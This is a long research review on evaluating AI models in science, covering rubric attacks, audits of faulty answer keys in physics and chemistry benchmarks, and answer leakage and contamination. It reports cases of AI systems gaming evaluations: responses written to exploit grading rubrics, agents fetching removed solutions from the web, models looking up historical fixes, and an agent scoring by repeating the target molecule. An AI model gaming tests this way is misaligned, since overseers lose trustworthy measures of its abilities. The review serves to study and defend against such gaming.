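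Eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5 then wrote a response to exploit each rubric, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the response, and Opus checked whether it broke the team's rules for an honest answer. A rubric failed if a dishonest response scored at least as high as the honest one. Between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed, depending on which model wrote them.

On 45 especially difficult questions, the failure rates ran from 36% to 98%. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered their rates from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Rubrics based on the team's own honesty rules never failed, but that result was likely because the checker used the same rules. The rates also depend on which model does the checking. On the same set of rubrics, responses and scores, Qin and colleagues found a failure rate of 33.3% with Claude Opus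 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study shows that a determined attacker can find these weaknesses, but it trained no policies, so it doesn't show how often training would find them.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair rubrics. One model writes a response that earns full marks but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the response loses points. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric required a definition of convergence but didn't include the correct one, so a wrong definition passed. The revised rubric included the correct definition.

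The team tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. The average number of criteria barely changed, so longer lists don't explain the improvement. In training experiments with three policies, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The training prompts came from general chat, though, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. A repair model might also find it harder to spot a defect in a specialised scientific argument than in a wrong definition.

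### A trial with human graders

Researchers have used three of these remedies (a stronger judge, dropout and ProRubric) to train policies on science prompts. In each case, most of the evidence that the answers improved came from language-model judges. Two of these judges disagreed sharply about the same science responses, so adding more is unlikely to establish whether the answers are better.

In Goel and colleagues' study, experts preferred the rubric-trained policy's research plans. This is the closest human evidence, and it suggests that a higher rubric score can go with better work. But that training had a word limit, which curbed the padding that hurt the medical policies, and a plan makes fewer factual claims than an explanation.

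A decisive trial would use new open-ended questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Researchers would train several copies of a policy with ordinary rubric rewards and a strong judge, and further copies with each remedy. Specialists would compare the trained models' responses with the original model's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which response. They would also mark every false claim, because a reader's overall impression can depend on tone. In half of the comparisons, both models would have the same word limit, to separate the effect of length from that of content. A second group of specialists would grade the responses against the rubrics to show how much of the credit given by the training judge was deserved.

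With 400 questions on which the specialists reached a clear preference, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a preference of 55% would be two standard errors above an even split. If three specialists each spent 45 minutes judging a pair, as in Goel and colleagues' study, comparing two models on 400 questions would take 900 hours of expert time.

If the specialists preferred the trained policy's answers at equal length and found no more false claims in them than in the original model's, developers could treat a strong judge's rubric scores as a fair guide to the quality of scientific answers. If the second group confirmed the rubric scores but the first group still preferred the original model's answers, the rubrics would be at fault, and a better judge would not help.

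## Do low benchmark scores reflect the models or faulty tests?

By summer 2026, language models had helped settle long-standing conjectures in mathematics, but they still did badly on tests of advanced physics. GPT-5.6-Sol, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges. It scored 47.3% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of 2,500 expert-level questions.

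Models may score low on physics benchmarks because physics needs skills that mathematics doesn't, such as deciding how to model a situation and which effects to ignore. If so, the weakness is real, and developers should train their models harder on physics. But the models may also have given correct answers that the tests marked wrong. Physicists who used the models in their own work reported strong abilities, which suggests that the tests are at fault. Someone has to check the failures one at a time to find out which explanation is right.

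### An audit of six physics tests

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six physics tests in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Their 39 auditors were professors and graduate researchers, nearly all at Yale University. The trading firm Jump Trading took part in the work and helped pay for it. Three of the tests use existing exercises and exam questions: UGPhysics at undergraduate level, PHYBench up to olympiad level, and the more advanced PRISM-Physics. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: CritPt, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. The audit covered only text questions with a definite final answer.

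GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each question from Humanity's Last Exam and PHYBench, and one attempt at each question from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics. From these four tests, the auditors reviewed only the 250 questions on which every attempt failed. They also reviewed all 50 questions from CMT-Benchmark and the 56 CritPt challenges for which they had enough specialists.

Each case got one of three labels. A benchmark error is a fault in the question or its reference answer, such as a missing assumption. A grader error means the grader rejected a correct answer to a sound question. A model error means the model gave a wrong answer to a sound question.

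Ansari and colleagues gave each model four attempts per question and report two scores. If a model answers question i correctly in c_i of its four attempts, and there are N questions, then

$$\text{mean@4}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{4},\qquad \text{pass@4}=\frac{\text{number of questions with } c_i\ge 1}{N}$$

Mean@4 is a model's average accuracy over four attempts at each question, and pass@4 is the share of questions it solves at least once in those attempts. On a two-question test, a model that solves one question in all four attempts and the other in only one has a mean@4 of 62.5% and a pass@4 of 100%.

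The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's mean@4 before and after the audit. The original CritPt score is an average over five attempts, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

| Test | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
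| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | – | 2 | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | – | 5 | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

Of the 308 errors in the table, 194 were faults of the benchmark, 95 of the grader and 19 of the model. The total includes faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, which the auditors recorded whether or not the model had failed them. On the other four tests, where every case was a failure, the model was at fault in 12 of 250, or about 5%. The model's true share may be higher, because a faulty question counted as a benchmark error even if the model's physics was also wrong.

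Some faults are easy to see. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two pairs of stars, and the answer key gives −√2. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be negative. The algebra in the worked solution is right, but the final arithmetic is wrong, and the answer should be 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed, yet the key gives 33 nanoseconds.

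### An equivalent formula and a missing convention

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball of the same weight P rests on top, and the solver has to find the tension in the rope. The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron. Each lower ball supports a third of the top ball's weight, and because the line between their centres is tilted, the top ball also pushes it outwards with a force of P/(3√2). The two stretches of rope that leave each lower ball pull it inwards with a combined force of √3 T. Setting the two forces equal gives

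$$T=\frac{P}{3\sqrt{3}\sqrt{2}}=\frac{P}{3\sqrt6}=\frac{\sqrt6\,P}{18}$$

GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. PHYBench's grader, which scores how closely two expressions match, still gave the model's answer a score of zero. A computer algebra system would have found that the two expressions are equivalent by subtracting one from the other.

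The question in CritPt's challenge 44 is faulty because it doesn't specify which of two common conventions it uses for spins. It concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes a magnet whose spins interact with each of their three neighbours along a different axis. The question sets the strength of all three interactions to 1 and asks, among other things, for the lowest energy to three decimal places. Physicists write spins either as Pauli matrices σ or as spin operators S = σ/2. Each interaction multiplies two spins, so using S makes every term, and therefore the energy, four times smaller.

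The auditor repaired the question by writing out the energy function with Pauli matrices. In compact form, it is

$$H=-\sum_{\alpha\in\{x,y,z\}}\;\sum_{\langle ij\rangle_\alpha}\sigma_i^\alpha\sigma_j^\alpha$$

where α is one of the three axes and the inner sum covers the pairs of neighbours that interact along it.

The auditors counted a missing assumption as a fault only if the answer depends on it and a reader can't infer it unambiguously. This takes judgment, and other specialists might decide differently. A defender of the original might say, for example, that a good physicist knows which convention people use for this model.

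### Objections to the audit

The most serious objection is that the scores before and after the audit cover different questions. In Humanity's Last Exam, the auditors dropped 86 of the 202 physics questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 86 in the audit run. The model's score was equivalent to solving about 95 questions before the audit (47.3% of 202) and about 91 afterwards (78.7% of 116), so the score rose because the test became shorter. On PHYBench, by contrast, the equivalent number rose from about 26 to 78, so most of that gain came from better grading.

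Ansari and colleagues acknowledge the difference but reply that the model had answered many of the dropped questions correctly and the key was wrong, so the audit didn't simply remove the questions the model found hard. The reliability of the 78.7% therefore depends on the auditors' verdicts on the 86 dropped questions. Across the four tests, two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures. They chose the same label for 140, and a third reviewer settled the other 56. Most of these disputes were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. Only 22 were about whether the model was at fault.

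Thirteen of those 22 were in Humanity's Last Exam. Even if all 13 had been decided against the model, and it had failed them on every attempt, its corrected score would still have been about 71%. This calculation doesn't account for any bias the two reviewers shared. Both saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which could have nudged them towards the same verdict.

Reviewing only failures also misses errors that raised the model's score. Nobody checked the answers that the graders accepted, which covered 252 questions on these four tests. Some may have matched a wrong answer key, which would make the corrected scores too high.

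CMT-Benchmark avoids most of these problems. The auditors reviewed every question, repaired 29 and dropped only one, and the same judge graded the answers before and after. The rise from 61.0% to 87.2% is therefore the cleanest result in the audit. However, a repair can change what a question tests. For one multiple-choice question, the original key was (a) and (c), and the model answered (a) and (b). The auditor added several missing assumptions and changed the key to (a), (b) and (c), which the model then matched.

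Of the three expert-written tests, CritPt shows the largest rise in score, but the evidence for that rise is the weakest. Its official answers are not public, so the auditors solved the challenges themselves. Before they changed the wording of any question, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they reviewed, so repairing the questions explains little of the rise from 32.3%. Most of the rise came from differences in the evaluation, including a new answer key and grader, and perhaps also the tools the model could use.

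The 16 challenges that the auditors dropped or never reviewed can't explain the rise either. If GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all of them, it would still have scored 67.5%, equivalent to solving about 47 of the 70. The auditors' answers could be wrong, though. A single specialist handled each challenge and could use AI tools, provided they verified the result themselves. If a specialist and a model made the same mistake, the new answer key would mark the model's wrong answer as correct.

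Ansari and colleagues point to a separate audit by Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements and reports a score of 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. This makes the high scores more believable, but Anthropic was testing its own model, and the questions, judge and number of attempts were different. Submitting the auditors' answers to the 35 unrepaired challenges through CritPt's official interface, which reports only total scores, would be a simple further check. A low total would show that the auditors' answers disagree with CritPt's answer key, but not which are right.

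### What the models still got wrong

Even on the corrected tests, GPT-5.6-Sol answered 45 questions correctly in at most one of four attempts. Some of its mistakes had little to do with physics. One question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which count the equivalent ways of drawing a diagram. In all four attempts, the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but reported the sum of their reciprocals, about 0.09.

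Other mistakes were more fundamental. In a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments land. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places don't describe the system at any one moment. In a question about superconductivity, the model overlooked a special case that the question explicitly allowed and that made its answer wrong.

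Smaller models still do badly on the repaired questions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 28.2% on the corrected CritPt and 38.8% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. High scores on closed questions also don't mean that a model can do research. Ansari and colleagues also had agents work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents had not fully solved any of them.

### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

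Doubts about Humanity's Last Exam began with its chemistry and biology questions. In July 2025, FutureHouse, the developer of ether0, published an audit of the answers in those subjects. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with one of its agents and independent experts. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

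The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, ran their own check and found a lower error rate of 18%, which they added to a revision of Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), *Humanity's Last Exam*. The two figures may differ partly because reviewers disagree about how to treat answers that depend on interpretation. Even at an 18% error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82%. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of vetted questions.

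### How a difficulty filter concentrates wrong keys

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's makers, who sign as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describe the low scores on their test as "partially by design". Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to about 6,000, and a final round left 2,500 for the public test, plus a private set.

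This filter keeps difficult questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and a model solves 90% of the 950 sound ones. It fails 95 of those, and if it never matches a wrong key, it is also marked wrong on the other 50. The filter keeps these 145 questions, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%.

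In general, if e is the share of wrong keys among the submissions and s is the share of sound questions that the model solves, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

$$e'=\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-s)}$$

The problem gets worse as models improve. With the same 5% of wrong keys, filtering with a model that solves half of the sound questions leaves a test with 9.5% wrong keys, while filtering with one that solves 99% leaves a test with 84%. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts produced a question that went forward. If each attempt had been a separate question and 5% had wrong keys, about 27% of the questions left after filtering would have had wrong keys. This calculation is only an illustration, because contributors could alter a question and try again, but it shows that an ordinary rate of mistakes could produce error rates like those the audits found.

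Human review should have caught many of these mistakes, but reviewers didn't have to check answers fully. They spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Contributors also had a reason to submit any question that stumped the models, because the benchmark's makers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for every accepted question.

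A test can seem sound at first and faulty later because wrong answer keys account for a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and models are marked wrong on all 200. A model that solves 40% of the 800 sound questions fails 480 of them, so the wrong keys account for 29% of its apparent failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound questions fails only 40 of them, so the wrong keys account for 83%.

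### Repairing the whole exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and worked solution, while several models made eight attempts at the question. Internal reviewers then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and a final group of experts chose or combined them. This added 1,143 revised questions to the accepted set. The other 689 remain uncertain, and each has a note on the kind of specialist who could resolve it.

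Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which the grader never uses, so the total overstates how many questions affected scores. The score gains give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10.0 points on the whole text-only exam. If the gain came entirely from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models.

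| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

After the corrections, every model scored at least slightly higher on the changed questions than on the whole exam. This would be expected if many of those questions had passed the difficulty filter because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were hard. Another possible explanation is that the new keys are biased towards answers that models tend to give, since models helped to propose them.

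GPT-5.2 still missed more than half of the questions on the corrected exam, doing much worse than GPT-5.6-Sol did in the Yale audit. GPT-5.2 is an older model, and the corrected exam still includes the uncertain questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys. Physics questions were especially hard to settle. Of those that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept unchanged, the reviewers judged only 30% to be properly stated and called most of the rest uncertain. In biology and medicine, the reviewers could usually reach a verdict. For example, one answer key gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of damage causing a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements.

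### Faults in a test of scientific programming

A single fault lowers scores more when questions build on one another. SciCode asks models to write programs for research problems, mostly in the natural sciences and mathematics. Each problem has several steps, and a model solves it only if the program for every step passes its tests. In mid-2026 the best models all scored close to 60% on the individual steps, and GPT-5.6-Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard.

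Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, audited the 65 problems used for testing. They ran each reference solution against its own tests and worked through the science again. One specialist audited each problem, and a second tried to refute every proposed fix. They found 263 defects, 192 of which could make the tests reject a correct program. After dropping one problem that had no unique answer, they found at least one such defect in 58 of the remaining 64.

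The most common fault was an unstated convention, as in the Kitaev question. Other faults were specific to programming. A test of a helium wavefunction required agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, which is tighter than ordinary computer arithmetic can reliably achieve. A simulation of the same atom passed only if it used a particular sequence of random numbers. The corrected test checks that the average energy is within 0.05 hartree, the standard unit for atomic energies, of helium's known value. Finding most of the 192 defects took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. The team also tightened eight tests that had been too lenient.

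Hu and colleagues then tested 12 models on both versions. The models solved 45–60% of steps on the original test and 84–98% on the corrected one. For complete problems, the range rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro ranked first on complete problems in the original test but sixth in the corrected one. BenchFlow's SciCode scores for a model before and after training on physics tasks, 51.6% and 56.1%, are in the range where the original test separates models poorly.

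The corrections may also have made the problems easier. The team used the corrected tests to regrade programs that models had written for the original questions. GPT-5.5's programs passed 160 of 287 steps under the original tests and 200 under the corrected ones. When it wrote new programs for the corrected questions, it passed 273. Better grading alone accounts for 40 of the 113 extra steps, or 35%, and for three other models the share was 20% to 27%. The rest came from clearer questions and from the models trying again, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

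Hu and colleagues argue that they added only what a well-posed problem needs, and they published every change so that others can check. But all the reviewers co-wrote the study, and no outside group has reviewed the corrections blind. The corrected test also gives models background notes written by experts. Without the notes, three leading models solved 52% to 66% of the complete problems, so this harder version still leaves room for improvement.

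### Faulty keys as rewards

If developers reuse a question with a faulty key in training, they reward the mistake in the key. Suppose a model answers the question about the stars several times, and one response makes the same mistake. Only that response earns a reward, so the update makes the mistake more likely and the correct arithmetic less likely. Zhu and Kang found that enough updates of this kind make a model measurably worse.

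If the Kitaev question omits its convention and the answer key assumes Pauli matrices, the model learns during training to assume them too, without saying so. A response that pointed out the ambiguity and worked out the energy under both conventions might get no reward, although a physicist would prefer it.

Developers can also increase the share of training questions with wrong answer keys when they select questions by difficulty. Chen and colleagues discarded the questions that a model solved in all eight attempts, which removes many sound questions but very few with wrong keys. Discarding the questions that the model being trained never solves would remove many wrong keys, but also the hardest sound questions. Ansari and colleagues advise developers to expect some faulty keys and use training methods that tolerate them.

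### How to review an answer key

In a sound review, a specialist first solves the question without seeing anyone else's answer. The auditors of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark came close to this, since they were instructed to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. The specialist then compares the result with the answer key and a strong model's answer, ideally without knowing which is which. A second specialist does the same independently, and a third settles any disagreement. The reviewers should publish how often they disagreed, as the Yale team did for four of its tests.

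Reviewers also need the option to mark a question as uncertain. If they could only call questions sound or faulty, they would have to guess about many of the 689 that Zhai and colleagues marked uncertain. Users of the test can also report scores with and without the questions marked uncertain.

Reviewers can use models to decide which questions to check first, starting with those where several strong models give the same answer but the answer key has a different one. Chandra and colleagues found mistakes in expert solutions this way while building TheoPhysEval. The models may have learned the same mistake, though, so a specialist still has to decide whether the key is wrong.

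The review should include a random sample of answers that the grader accepted. If specialists check 100 of them and find no mistakes, probably less than 3% of all accepted answers are wrong. The reviewers should then regrade the old responses with the corrected key, collect new responses to the repaired questions, and report both results for the same set of questions. This would show how much of any increase in score comes from better grading and how much from clearer questions or a shorter test.

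Filtering by difficulty can still be useful because it leaves fewer questions to check. In the earlier example, two specialists who each spent an hour on a question would need 2,000 hours for all 1,000 submissions, but only 290 hours for the 145 that the model failed. The saving is worthwhile only if they check all 145 in full, since they should expect about a third of the answer keys to be wrong.

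## Can an evaluation be kept from the model it tests?

A test with a perfect answer key still gives a misleading score if the model can get the answers without solving the problems. This is called answer leakage, and it can happen in training or during the test. A careful developer can prevent some leaks but will find others hard to prevent, because no one can search trillions of words of training text for every rewording of a question.

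### Test questions in the training data

An evaluation reaches a model most directly when the developer trains on the test itself. All 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond also belong to the full GPQA set, so a developer who trains on the full set and then reports a Diamond score has trained on every test question. Accidental exposure is probably more common. It happens when people post test questions and solutions on forums and in code repositories, and developers collect those pages as training text.

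In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such accidents by giving models the first 60% of each problem in several tests and checking whether the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
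| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could not do this with LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, so skill at guessing how a problem ends doesn't explain the result. The model had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 before.

Contamination varies from test to test. MinervaMath's 272 problems come from university courses, many of them in science, and the Qwen model completed only one. A Qwen result on a science test is therefore not automatically suspect, but someone has to check each test for contamination.

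Test questions can also enter a model's training data through reinforcement learning. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, had reported its score on ZebraLogic, a logic test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test in the model's reinforcement learning data (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). The developers have since fixed the error.

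Reinforcement learning on test questions seems to inflate scores less than training on written solutions, because the reward depends only on whether the model's own answer was right. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports no significant benefit from including test questions in a short reinforcement learning run. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), a model's accuracy after training was 8.2 percentage points higher on 64 questions used in training than on 64 similar questions it had not seen. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 15.9 points, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

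### Why random rewards raised a score

Qwen's memorization of MATH-500 is central to a dispute about what models learn from reinforcement learning. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the model should have learned nothing from them.

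Wu and colleagues think the training prompted the model to recall answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesises that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Wu and colleagues tested their idea with new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on these problems, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse.

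A rival explanation is the training algorithm. Random advantages should cancel out on average, but GRPO's cap on each update affects likely and unlikely words differently. If the cap blocks further pushes once a word's probability has risen or fallen by 20%, a word with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit of 0.72 but not the upper limit of 1.08. The cap therefore blocks some downward pushes on such a word but no upward ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits and helps if those habits are good. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It found that random rewards with a cap mainly change how varied the model's responses are.

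It is also possible that the model already had the skill and its starting score understated it. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much worse when they wrapped each question in the standard chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it got without that format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random text. The outcome depended heavily on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Because random text contains no problem to remember, this suggests that an instruction alone can bring out useful behaviour.

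Each of these explanations may account for part of the 21.4 points. The arithmetic experiment is inconclusive because long sums differ from the word problems in MATH-500, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. New word problems of similar difficulty would make a fairer test. The evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500 is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how random rewards work. In science, researchers should include a run with random rewards and a second family of models before crediting a new training method with a gain.

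### Near-copies of test questions

Developers usually filter their training data for text that overlaps with known tests. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters. Such filters miss test questions that appear in the training data in different words.

Suppose a paper reports that a catalyst lowers a reaction's activation energy from 80 to 40 kilojoules per mole. A training question asks for the new activation energy, and a test question asks by what fraction the catalyst reduced it. The questions share little wording, but a model that has learned the answer to the first has most of what it needs to answer the second. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found near-duplicates even within individual tests, partly because the test writers based several questions on one document. The risk of such overlap is high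 in science because developers extract training questions from the same kinds of textbooks and papers that test writers use.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its earlier training text for passages close in meaning to test questions, then had a language model judge whether each was a true near-copy. They found near-copies of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks. Many programmers have written code for such basic tasks, which makes the MBPP result less alarming. But no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the near-copies.

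The team then trained models on artificial near-copies of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Near-copies made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate the team had estimated for real data. Scores on the other half of the test rose by 10 to 11 points, but the near-copies mostly didn't improve scores on related tests. The models had apparently learned to answer MuSR questions rather than to reason better. The experiment is a simulation, since the search found no real near-copies of MuSR, and one of the related tests was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance. Still, Spiesberger and colleagues show that withholding half of a test doesn't fully protect that half.

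### Answers found by searching the web

Agents that can search the web may find a test's answers while taking it. Han and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a set of factual questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of websites. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on five medical tests and 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They distinguished between search results that only point to a test, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain the question and its answer.

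One study concludes that leakage can inflate an agent's score on questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4 points. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which no search result pointed to a likely source of test material. But leakage may not explain the whole gap, because a link to a data-sharing site doesn't show that the agent saw the answer, and the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. The study's detector found a page with both the question and the answer for only three of the 149 questions. The agent got all three right, so copying from these pages accounts for at most 2 points. The true figure could be a little higher if the detector missed some pages.

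Older tests leak far more. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, the agent found nearly a quarter of the answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leakage could have added only about 2 points.

Blocking sites known to contain the answers helps only if the answers are not available elsewhere. An agent called Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the 100 MedQA answers. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, its leakage rate was 78%. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test, because a good researcher would also find the right paper.

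### Solutions in task files and hints in questions

Environments can leak answers through their files and messages. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, audited the 147 environments they were using to train a model and found that 60 gave the model the reference answer in some form, most often in the feedback on an attempt. Other environments left solutions in places the agent could reach.

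Agents often find another route to the answers when one is closed. After the team removed the solutions from the stored history of one set of programming tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched them from the web. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest. Replication tasks in science carry the same risk. An agent working on a Replica task could search the internet for the missing figure, although the judge might notice this in the record of the attempt.

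*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can find faults in software. GPT-5.4 appeared to look up the historical fix in 102 of 360 attempts. When the developers removed everything recorded after the fault, the number fell to 4. Automatic searches for leaks raise false alarms. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a search of seven tasks returned 348 hits, but people who read them found no real leaks.

Sometimes the question itself contains too much of the answer. In DistDebug-Bench, 54 of the 120 fault reports named the exact file or function at fault. One Avalon environment asked for the starting materials needed to make a molecule and scored each answer by its similarity to the true ones. An agent that repeated the target molecule scored 0.67, more than the average for genuine attempts that were wrong.

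It can be hard to tell a hint from a fair clue. In one published FrontierScience problem, the solver has to identify five unknown compounds. The problem describes the structure of the first and gives its molar mass, but also includes the fact that it can be made by dehydrating sugars such as xylose. Many chemists would recognise furfural from that fact alone, though they would still have to deduce the other four compounds.

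### Tuning on the test

A developer can also overfit to a test without training on its questions, by using its scores to make decisions. Suppose ten versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 60% on questions like the 198 in GPQA Diamond. Each version's score on the test then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 65% on average, and a developer who reports only that score overstates the model's ability by about 5 points. Versions from one training run make similar mistakes, so the overstatement is usually smaller.

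Gunjal and colleagues matched their science training questions to GPQA-Diamond's topics. This is legitimate if the aim is to improve in those topics, but it makes the score weaker evidence of ability in the rest of science.

A developer can go further and use the test's grader as a training reward. To prevent this, *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of web search, published only ten development tasks and requires participants to submit their answers to the organisers for scoring.

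### Detecting contamination after reinforcement learning

Most methods for detecting contamination rely on a model assigning unusually high probability to text it has trained on. Reinforcement learning weakens this signal because the model learns from its own responses rather than from a fixed text. Researchers measure a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training question above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

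Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, look instead for rigid reasoning. They ask the model to solve a problem, show it its own solution, and ask for a different one. At each word, they measure how undecided the model was by the entropy

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where p_t(v) is the probability of choosing word v at position t. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when many words are equally likely. The contamination score compares the entropy sequences of the two solutions, E₁ and E₂:

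$$S=\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(L_1,L_2)}{\max(L_1,L_2)}$$

Here L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the solutions, and the shorter sequence is padded with zeros. A model that has trained on the problem should have trouble leaving its rewarded path, so its score should be high. The method averaged an AUC of 0.70 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 on another, while existing methods averaged between 0.42 and 0.59. Tao and colleagues tested it on mathematics and logic, not science.

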